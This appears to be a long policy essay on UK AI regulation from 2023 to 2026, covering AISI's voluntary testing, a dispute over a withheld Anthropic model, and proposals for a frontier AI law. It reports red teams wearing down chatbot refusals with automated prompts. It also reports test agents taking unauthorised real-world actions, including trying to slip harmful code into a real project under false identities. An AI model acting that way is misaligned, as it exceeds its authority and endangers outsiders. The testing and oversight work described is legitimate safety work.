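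In the second experiment, however, the only one with British participants, existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop, but all its participants were American. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong distraction effect on the American public, but weaker evidence about the British public.

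The survey also cannot show what happened in Whitehall. Respondents can worry more about every risk at once, but ministers have limited time, and a day at a summit is a day not working on facial recognition. The participants also answered immediately after reading a few headlines, whereas officials worked on frontier AI for months.

### Ministers' time and public money

There is some evidence that the summit took up time needed to address present harms. Mian told MPs that Sunak and the technology secretary had "dedicated a massive amount of time to this". His department had hoped to publish its response to the white paper consultation in 2023 but did not do so until February 2024. When the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes before the coming election, Mian had no answer ready.

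However, much of the neglect of present harms began before the interest in extinction. In 2021 ministers proposed a standard for public bodies to disclose how they used algorithms. Clark pointed out that it was voluntary, that it had produced only six reports, and that the white paper of March 2023 did not mention it. The white paper, which also refused to create new rights to redress, came out before the summit and two months before Sunak's meeting with the company heads.

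The legislative record gives even less support to the claim that concern about extinction drew attention away from present harms. The King's Speech of November 2023 contained no AI bill, so concern about extinction took no parliamentary time from other issues. Mian could point to several measures on more ordinary harms, including the new Online Safety Act and bills on data protection and digital markets. Clark thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if no other regulator needed its powers changed. He was probably right, but the obstacle was that the government did not want an AI bill of any kind.

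Ministers' spending seems to support the criticism that attention to extinction displaced present harms. They gave frontier AI safety £100 million over two financial years and promised to continue at that level until the end of the decade. In February 2024 they allocated £10 million, a tenth as much, to help existing regulators deal with AI, and that was shared between bodies covering most of the economy.

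The funding gap is smaller than it looks, because regulators such as the ICO also pay for AI work out of their ordinary budgets, and Mian gave no total for that. The £100 million paid for work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and some on bias, as well as on extinction. A new laboratory with specialist staff also costs more than extra training for an existing regulator. Even so, the government had chosen to rely on its regulators and gave them very little help. The figures show that ministers put frontier safety ahead of the regulators' capacity. To prove displacement, critics would also need evidence that the Treasury would have given the regulators more without the taskforce, and none has come to light.

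The American measures that Clark read out to the committee suggest that governments did not have to choose between addressing present harms and extinction risk. Biden's officials were drafting rules for federal agencies on facial matching, tenant screening and asylum decisions in the same weeks as they set up a testing institute. Britain could also have done both but failed to.

### Whether the companies got what they wanted

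The companies had offered Sunak voluntary measures in May 2023, and by November Britain had a voluntary testing scheme. Nine developers accepted it, and Clifford admitted that they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The government asked them only for the kind of access the public would have, not for the full model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). At AISI's launch, the government advertised it as "backed by leading AI companies and nations".

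This result suited the companies, but LeCun had predicted a different one. Britain did not introduce a licence, restrict open models or impose any safety test that a small company could fail. Clifford told MPs there was "a huge risk" that only big developers would be able to afford to comply with safety rules, and that the government had avoided this by concentrating on the few companies that built the most powerful models. He said that anyone building an unusually powerful system should face unusual scrutiny. His answer is convincing on that point, since the smaller firms that use those models had no rules to comply with.

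Sunak's government chose guidance over legislation in March, before he met the company heads. The companies may well have volunteered for testing in the hope of avoiding a law, but they hardly needed to lobby for a policy that ministers already held.

AI companies had a better chance of influencing which dangers ministers thought about than which rules they adopted. Amba Kak, executive director of the research group AI Now Institute, said there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", a claim more about the agenda than the rules. The best evidence for it is Sunak's joint statement with the company heads. But he also heard the same fear of extinction from academics with nothing to sell, and he did not adopt the remedy many of them wanted.

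It is harder to say whether the warnings worked as advertising. Investors were putting large sums into AI companies whose leaders talked about extinction, but also into Meta and Cohere, where senior people dismissed it. Nobody has measured how much of this investment the warnings attracted. The government also had a commercial reason to promote safety. Clifford told MPs that the "only AI that will be adopted is safe AI". By that reasoning, a state institute that tested models could make them easier to sell. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by critics of the extinction argument, concedes that talk of rogue machines draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, but warns that such an emotive subject could backfire.

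Nature's editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of "actual risks". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, objects to setting aside the question of extinction risk in this way. The objection is good, because calling only present harms "actual" assumes an answer to that question, on which experts disagree.

### How the charges look after 2025

In 2025 ministers renamed AISI and narrowed its work to security. Bias of the kind Clifford had described to MPs no longer fitted easily into its remit, and it lost ground mostly to other present harms, such as cyberattacks and fraud. Ministers were more concerned with economic growth, the aim of the 2026 bill to relax rules for new AI products. That concern probably did more than fear of extinction to displace the interests of the rejected job applicant.

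In Britain in 2023, the argument over donors came from campaigners who wanted more protection from technology companies. By November 2025, it was coming from an opponent of regulation. Roytburg (2025) described attacks by David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, on a "doomer industrial complex" linked to effective altruism. AlgorithmWatch (2025), a civil society group, accepted that long-term risks deserve serious attention, but objected that movements such as effective altruism receive outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley.

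The charge of regulatory capture became stronger in July 2026, by which time the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published detailed requests for regulation within a five-week period. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their proposals, each of which borrows from an existing body. The table compares the proposals with the closest equivalents Britain had at the end of November.

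| Who asked | Model | Request | Nearest British equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The US aviation regulator | A federal agency that can block a model's release from the first day | None; AISI cannot block a release |
| Hassabis | The body that polices American stockbrokers | A standards body that industry funds and government oversees, with voluntary reviews at first | AISI, which is also voluntary but runs on public money |
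| Altman | The international nuclear inspectorate | A US-led forum that certifies countries and companies | None; Andy Burnham hopes to agree safeguards through the G20 |

LeCun could fairly say that he had predicted this. Axios noted that the big laboratories already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, and that start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Hassabis's plan deserves the most suspicion of favouring the big laboratories, because companies have some influence over a body they fund to oversee them. Amodei's is harder to dismiss as self-serving, since the first release his proposed agency blocked might be one of Anthropic's. All three confined their proposals to the most powerful models, which protects small firms that build products on top of those models but not a new company trying to build a rival one.

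All three also wanted the United States to set the terms, and the companies can hardly have captured a British regulator, since none exists. They do still have access to the Prime Minister. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis in the days around his statement on human control, and quotes Politico's view that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has kept his "good standing with the tech industry". If ministers do write binding rules, the details will be a better test of capture than anyone had in 2023, particularly who pays for the testing, who writes the standards, and whether a newcomer could afford to meet them.

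## Voluntary testing by a state institute

Britain's main response to the risks of frontier AI has been to test models by agreement with the companies that build them. AISI examines the models that developers choose to share, often before release, and reports its findings to the developers and to ministers. It cannot compel access to a model or block its release. The argument for voluntary testing is that a government can start quickly, that companies are more open with a partner than with a regulator, and that a British law might not secure access to models built in California. News in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI tested this argument.

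### Money, staff and powers

The institute grew out of the £100 million taskforce of 2023, which Ian Hogarth chaired. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees and was backed by £360 million of government money, according to The Star. It now costs about £60 million a year, so that sum would last about six years. Its staff come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000.

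Other governments have copied the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries. Britain helped to set up several of these bodies, and some use Inspect, the testing software that AISI gives away.

AISI has quickly gained expertise since 2023 but no further legal authority. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the minister replied in writing that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This was the white paper's reasoning, and it did not answer the question, which was about a body that tests the models themselves. Peers and MPs have since proposed several ways to give the institute powers.

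### How a test works

Testing before release starts when a company offers AISI a model. The company chooses which model to offer, how long before launch to offer it, and on what terms. After release, AISI depends less on the company's goodwill, since it can use a product as any customer would. It can also download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run.

To test an unreleased model, AISI mainly needs a connection through which it can send questions and tasks, and the company can keep the weights to itself. The institute's researchers do not learn how the company trained the model. This handicaps their testing because they may be unable to tell whether the model worked out a solution or was trained on something similar.

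Some tests require more access than the public gets. Publicly available models refuse many dangerous requests, and developers may add classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block such requests. These protections hide what a model could do for someone who got round them. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AISI therefore ran models with the developers' classifiers switched off in its July 2026 cyber tests.

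Researchers test a model's abilities separately from its safeguards. To measure hacking ability, they put an AI agent (a model that can use software tools and act over many steps) into a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and give it a target. To test safeguards, a red team plays the attacker. The Star describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The red team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours. Other staff study whether models can manipulate people, and whether they detect tests and behave differently during them.

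AISI then gives its findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. It also shares results with national security agencies and publishes some of them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with "a large number" of vulnerabilities before release because of AISI's tests. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim, because the institute keeps much of its research private. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their newest models before release, Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing.

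If the results are bad, the company decides what happens next. It may delay the launch, restrict who can use the model, add safeguards, or release the model as planned. AISI can warn ministers, and ministers can call the chief executive, but neither can order the company to wait.

### What companies promised at Bletchley Park and Seoul

The testing plan that governments and companies backed at Bletchley Park set no notice period, did not define access and included no penalty for refusal. In April 2024 Politico reported that several of the leading developers had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) a model to test before release. Later that year AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

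By October 2025 AISI had tested over 30 models, according to another of Narayan's answers. The total includes tests done after release, so it is a poor measure of how well companies kept the Bletchley promise.

The second set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. As written, these commitments went much further than the promises made at Bletchley, because a company that kept its word might have to abandon a model. But each company sets its own limit and judges for itself whether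 a model has crossed it.

The Seoul commitments are much weaker on outside testing. Companies agreed to consider evaluations by independent testers and by their "home governments", as appropriate, and to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". The home government of OpenAI and Anthropic is the US government, so neither company would clearly break its commitments by refusing AISI access to a model.

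Most of the biggest signatories published a framework by the deadline or soon after, but some smaller ones did not. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing its safety testing at the time. Google said it was honouring the commitments, and no public body had the authority to decide who was right.

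### The change of name in 2025

Peter Kyle, Keir Starmer's technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He explained the decision ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee.

The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle (2025) left to other programmes in his department. It would continue its work on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. He also set up a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

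Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* mocked a government "now unburdened by those pesky ethics" and noted that Britain had declined that same week to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at the Paris summit. The criticism is fair on bias, but the end of Kyle's letter shows that the government was still worried about uncontrolled AI despite the institute's new name.

In the last substantive paragraph, Kyle cites the 2025 edition of Yoshua Bengio's international report. He writes that the country must consider the possibility that, without people checking and directing AI, risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He adds that nobody yet knows the full extent of these risks and that "we cannot afford to ignore them". He does not mention extinction, and he presents the danger as a possibility that scientists have raised. Still, a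 Cabinet minister told Parliament in writing that an AI system could be a threat even if nobody uses it maliciously.

Narayan's answer of March 2026 confirms that AISI, under its new name, still studies whether models are becoming able to evade human control and how inclined they are to do so. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that the Alignment Project, a public research fund, pays for work on unintended autonomous behaviour and possible loss of control.

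### What AISI has found

AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public overview of its two years of tests, in December 2025. The best models of 2025 could complete about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Safeguards had also improved. The red team needed ten minutes to find a general method of getting one model to help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. It found such a method for every system it tested. Companies can evidently make their safeguards much harder to break, which will deter an impatient criminal but probably not a hostile state.

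In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, saying that it might find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. AISI was able to check this claim, which a sceptic could have taken for advertising, using a range called The Last Ones that simulates a 32-step attack on the network of a small, weakly defended company. A skilled human hacker would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, and the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could do it much faster. It published its findings on Mythos six days after the announcement, providing evidence for Anthropic's warning from outside the company.

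From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 cyber tests with agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave them access to the internet. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, a result AISI had not been looking for. Some of these actions affected real people and systems outside the test. Agents based on Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get harmful code into a real software project. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

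About one in twelve runs went wrong, but that rate cannbe applied to everyday products because ordinary customers do not use models with the classifiers off. The episode still resembles what Kyle had described 17 months earlier, since no malicious person directed the agents to leave the test. It also reflects badly on AISI, a state body set up to reduce risk, because its own experiment exposed strangers to risk. AISI changed its procedures afterwards and called the incident evidence of "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

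On 1 December 2026, the day after Andy Burnham's statement on human control, AISI reported on a much harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with modern security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it, with help from an American security firm and advice from the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

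Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives these figures for the median run:

| Model | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, which may be the time for its first or fastest run. On either figure, the newer model completed the test that AISI had designed to be its hardest, at a cost of less than $200.

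Several conditions favoured the attacker. The models' safeguards were off and no human defenders were watching. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer systems before reaching the protected ones, but a mistake in the router's settings let them skip that step. The simulated company was small and kept everything on its own premises, which few organisations now do. However, AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could make the models more effective.

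The NCSC responded by telling organisations to review their risk assessments and to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also admitted that only the urgency of his recommendations was new. AISI's findings have changed official advice and the institute's own methods but have not yet changed the law.

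Testing before release also gains less time than it used to. The AI Security Institute estimates on its website that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A company can add safeguards to its own model after a bad test, but within the year anyone may be able to download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

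### The model Anthropic withheld

On 8 July 2026, Narayan defended voluntary testing to the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He did not rule out legislation, but pointed out that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Within two months, Anthropic launched a model that AISI had not seen.

Relations with Washington had been difficult since June, when the American government temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A minister told the House of Lords that month that AISI had tested both models before their release. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations only. The Financial Times reported about a week later that AISI was not among the testers. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the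 first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing.

Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of the newspaper's report. The week before, Anthropic had said it was working with the American government to widen access in the United States and abroad as soon as possible. Later it said just that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Bloomberg reported that AISI got no explanation.

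The British government publicly maintained that little had changed. The Cabinet Office said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. In private, officials told the Financial Times they feared that AISI was about to lose access to the most advanced models, and some suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold this model back.

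Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, which supported the suspicion. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed official who said this had been American policy "with every new frontier model". Either the Americans had finished testing GPT-6 Astra before AISI received it, or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed. The stated purpose was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Nobody has published the request, so it is unclear whether it reached Anthropic before 1 September or whether the company acted partly on its own judgement.

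AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that its relationships still allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a sensible defence if the aim is to track AI capabilities in general, because leading companies tend to reach similar abilities within months of each other. It is less convincing on safety. In the July tests, one company's model took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, so a good result for OpenAI's model may be very weak evidence of how Anthropic's will behave.

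The dispute ended in October. The Telegraph reported on the 11th that the White House had dropped its request, and Narayan announced the next day that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on other people's technology had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome could be.

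Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, counting from Politico's report. By then, nearly six weeks had passed since the launch of Mythos 5.1. Narayan's assurance was about "the latest generation of models" and did not mention Mythos 5.1 by name.

### MPs' exchange with AISI

The Business and Trade Committee also had trouble getting access to AISI. In July it asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. AISI took almost two months to answer, then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to de Zoete, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," and demanded a reply by 15 September (Byrne, 2026, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

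AISI worked on the July incident and the tests of GPT-6 Astra that summer, but it publishes only part of its work. Parliament can hardly judge the voluntary system without questioning the people who run it.

Byrne also wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. In his reply a week later, Narayan (2026) denied having sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject and enclosed an article he had written for The Times. He said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing to any of them.

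AISI finally appeared on 13 October before the committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Earlier that day, MPs had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they worked with the institute. Developers assured MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but each applied its own safety standard, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Byrne said afterwards that senior officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act.

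In its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's "invaluable work" but said voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the state disagree about whether a model is safe.

### Whether consent is still enough

The argument that voluntary testing could begin sooner than statutory testing has held up well. Sunak's government had a working team within months, while the AI bill that Labour promised in 2024 has still not appeared. If testing had depended on that bill, the institute would have had no findings on Mythos to report in April 2026.

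Trust has also brought benefits. Companies have let a foreign government's staff examine unreleased products, sometimes with the protections off, and have fixed the problems those staff found. They might well share less with a body that could use the findings to fine them. But the September dispute showed how little AISI could rely on that trust, since Anthropic did not even tell the institute why it had been left out. A voluntary system also depends on more parties' consent than ministers usually admit, because the White House had to be willing as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

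A statute would not necessarily have given AISI access to the model. A duty to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain would not have applied, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers. If Parliament had also claimed a right to inspect models abroad, Anthropic would have had to choose between a British law and a request from its own government, and it would very probably have followed the request. Diplomacy restored access in October, and Britain, as a small country, will continue to need diplomacy whatever laws Parliament passes.

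The case for relying on companies' consent looks much weaker once a test has found a dangerous fault. If AISI finds one in a model that is about to go on sale in Britain, the government knows about the danger and Parliament has the power to regulate the model, but at present the government can only ask the company to wait.

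## Binding rules for developers of the most powerful models

Under a frontier AI law, a company that wanted to sell a new model in Britain might have to submit it to AISI first, tell a regulator how it would fix any dangerous fault, and delay the launch until it had done so. Labour promised binding rules for developers in 2024, but by December 2026 ministers had not published a bill.

### What a frontier AI law would contain

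Such a law must first define which developers it covers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper that the think tank wrote with academics, compares several ways of doing this. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for the computing power used in training, at 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). President Biden's executive order set its threshold ten times higher. A Californian bill, which the state's governor later vetoed, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. These figures are fairly easy to check but only loosely related to danger, since training costs may fall and someone could build a small model for a harmful purpose. The institute therefore recommended combining several measures and letting officials update them, instead of fixing a number in an Act.

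The law must also specify what the covered companies have to do. The usual starting point is the safety promises many of them made at Seoul in 2024. Parliament could add compulsory testing by outsiders, a duty to report incidents, independent audits, and protection for employees who raise concerns. The Tony Blair Institute warned against simply writing the Seoul promises into an Act, because not all of them would be easy to turn into legal duties.

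The choice of regulator is more contentious. AISI has the expertise, but the Tony Blair Institute argued that companies would trust it less if it could punish them. The think tank proposed making AISI an independent statutory body that reports publicly on whether companies comply, while existing regulators enforce the rules. Ministers could impose penalties, with safeguards against political misuse, until Parliament had settled those regulators' responsibilities.

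Penalties could include fines, criminal charges, a delayed release, or exclusion from government contracts and British resources such as UK Biobank, a large health database. According to the paper, fines would probably not change companies' behaviour much. Losing public contracts might matter more to a company that wants to sell AI to the health service, though the government would then have to do without the product.

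### The conditions ministers set in February 2024

Rishi Sunak's government accepted much of the case for such a law before Labour took office. In its response to the white paper consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that developers of highly capable general-purpose systems "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities". It thought every country would need to legislate once people understood the risks better.

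The department illustrated the gap with a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British software company. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate because it is built on a foreign foundation model trained on biased employment records. Under equality law, the accountancy firm would usually be responsible and the software company might sometimes be, but it would be difficult to hold the model's developer responsible. The accountancy firm would probably pay for the fault, even though it knew the least about it.

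Officials suggested choosing the developers to cover by combining the computing power used in training with tests of what a model could do in risky areas. Possible duties included openness about training data, risk management, and action against misuse and unfair bias. However, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the government would consider legislating only under these conditions:

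- Existing safeguards were no longer adequate.
- Officials had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
- Ministers were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
- Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.
- New duties would reduce the risks significantly without unduly holding back innovation and competition.

These are sensible questions to ask before legislating, and by December 2026 some were much easier to answer. Several signatories had missed the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks and Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI, so it was hard to be confident that all the relevant companies would cooperate. On legal powers, the response itself admits that many regulators struggle to enforce existing rules against the developers of the most powerful models.

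Ministers could still argue that they had not found a well-targeted measure, or that any measure would hold back innovation too much. The department gave no figures or deadline, and gave no one outside government a role in judging whether ministers had met the conditions. Ministers could have used the list to justify either introducing a bill in 2026 or waiting.

### From the manifesto to the missing bill

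Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, the government weakened this to a promise to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", which committed it only to an attempt and left ministers to decide what was appropriate.

In a September 2024 paper, the Tony Blair Institute cited media reports that the planned bill would make the companies' voluntary promises legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. The institute advised the government to take its time over the details and suggested introducing the bill in early 2025, after the American election but before the EU finished its code of practice for general-purpose models.

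In Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes recalls talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024, but none appeared. The consultancy Handley Gill noted in evidence to Parliament that the government promised to "set out its approach on AI regulation" in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for increasing the use of AI. This was a much weaker commitment than a promise to legislate.

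The clearest change of plan came in June 2025. According to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report, the government postponed a narrow bill that would have required companies to submit large language models to AISI for testing. It wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, planned to introduce a "comprehensive" bill in the next session of Parliament that would also cover copyright.

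Copyright was fiercely disputed by then. The government was considering letting companies train models on protected work unless its owners opted out, and musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney objected. Peers voted to make AI companies disclose the protected material they used, but ministers refused to give way. Combining copyright with frontier safety, which may have looked efficient, meant that people who agreed about testing dangerous models would first have to settle the copyright dispute, including how to pay songwriters.

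The reported wish to stay in line with Washington is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 conditions, which concerned risk, existing powers, companies' cooperation and innovation, but not an American president's preferences. Ministers may still have been right to worry about the reaction, because access to American models depended partly on goodwill. But if that was the reason for the delay, more evidence about AI risk would not have brought the bill any closer.

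The bill's intended scope was also a problem. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the government had described it as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The witness expected it to do little about the effects of systems such as ChatGPT. A law that applies only to future models avoids a dispute with companies over their current products, but it doesn't cover those products even if they prove dangerous.

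Holmes had expected a consultation since autumn 2025, but it had not appeared by spring 2026, and the King's Speech in May contained no AI bill. He pointed out in Computer Weekly that the government thought it might need new laws on frontier AI, copyright, its proposed AI Growth Lab and chatbots. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, warned at the launch of Holmes's one-page case for legislation that waiting to see what happens turns into "whack-a-mole", in which ministers deal with each problem as it appears.

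Ministers had started to legislate in this way. In a Commons exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister defended the existing approach by citing the rules that apply when people use AI, the work of AISI, and new powers over illegal chatbot content in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds replied that AISI's testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images. Her example shows that a voluntary testing body can't prevent every harm, but compulsory tests for cyberattacks would not have stopped those images either. To prevent them, a law would need to name that harm or require companies to deal with foreseeable misuse in general.

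### What ministers have offered since October 2026

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an audience at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary." According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, he also told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Developers who ignored this advice would face no new penalty.

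His only legislative plan was to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the amendments would cover reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, the risks AI poses to essential services, and proper reviews after something goes wrong. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that the reporting duty might apply only to the "victims", the operators of essential services.

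If an AI agent escaped from a developer's test and damaged a hospital's systems, a reporting duty on operators would make the hospital report the damage. It would not make the developer report that the same agent had escaped twice before without hurting anyone. A government would most want to know about the earlier escapes, because at that point it could still prevent the damage. A reporting law for frontier AI therefore needs to cover the companies that run the tests.

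The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its call for an AI bill on 14 September. A government spokesperson replied that AI was advancing at an extraordinary pace and that Britain had the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. This did not answer the committee, because a well-funded institute can still lack legal powers. The government's formal reply was due by 14 November, but the deadline passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Privacy International and others wrote to the Prime Minister to complain.

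On 30 November Andy Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He proposed international guardrails under which developers would report incidents quickly and have independent experts check how they managed risks. Parliament could make both a duty for companies that sell models in Britain. Burnham instead asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

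### The proposals side by side

The main proposals differ so much in scope that politicians who support "an AI bill" can still disagree about what should be in it.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Main duties or powers | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Holmes's bill, 2023 | Developers and users of AI across the economy | Legal force for shared principles; transparency, labelling and audits | An AI Authority that coordinates existing regulators |
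| Labour manifesto, 2024 | The "handful" of companies with the most powerful models | "Binding regulation" | Not specified |
| Tony Blair Institute, 2024 | Well-resourced developers of highly capable models | Risk management and reporting, with details set later | Existing regulators, or ministers at first |
| Narrow bill, as reported before June 2025 | Developers of large language models | Submission of models to AISI | Not specified |
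| Ada Lovelace Institute, July 2026 | AI developers | Access for testing; conditions on release | A dedicated regulator |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | AI of all kinds, according to risk | Checks at every stage; prior approval for high-risk systems; submission of powerful models to AISI | A new oversight body, alongside a statutory AISI |
| Lord Tarassenko's amendments, 2026 | Part of the cyber bill | Statutory powers for AISI | AISI |

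Holmes's bill would most affect everyday uses of AI. In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, Holmes writes about scam victims, benefit claimants and job seekers, who need to know when AI has affected them and how to challenge the result. The 2023 white paper gave its principles no legal force, and he would put a similar set into statute. But the authority it proposes would mainly coordinate other regulators and might not be able to stop a dangerous model, so the bill addresses unfair decisions better than loss of control.

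In the June 2026 Lords debate, Holmes also asked for businesses to appoint officers responsible for AI. His fellow Conservative Lord Harper supported shared principles but opposed a single AI regulator, according to Parallel Parliament. He wanted existing regulators to apply the principles and weigh them against their duties on growth and innovation.

The human rights committee's plan is the broadest. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* explains that the new oversight body could test systems, block their launch, order their withdrawal from the market and punish companies that break its codes. It could also give individuals a remedy without expensive court cases. The committee would ban some uses of AI and, more controversially, the development of superintelligence.

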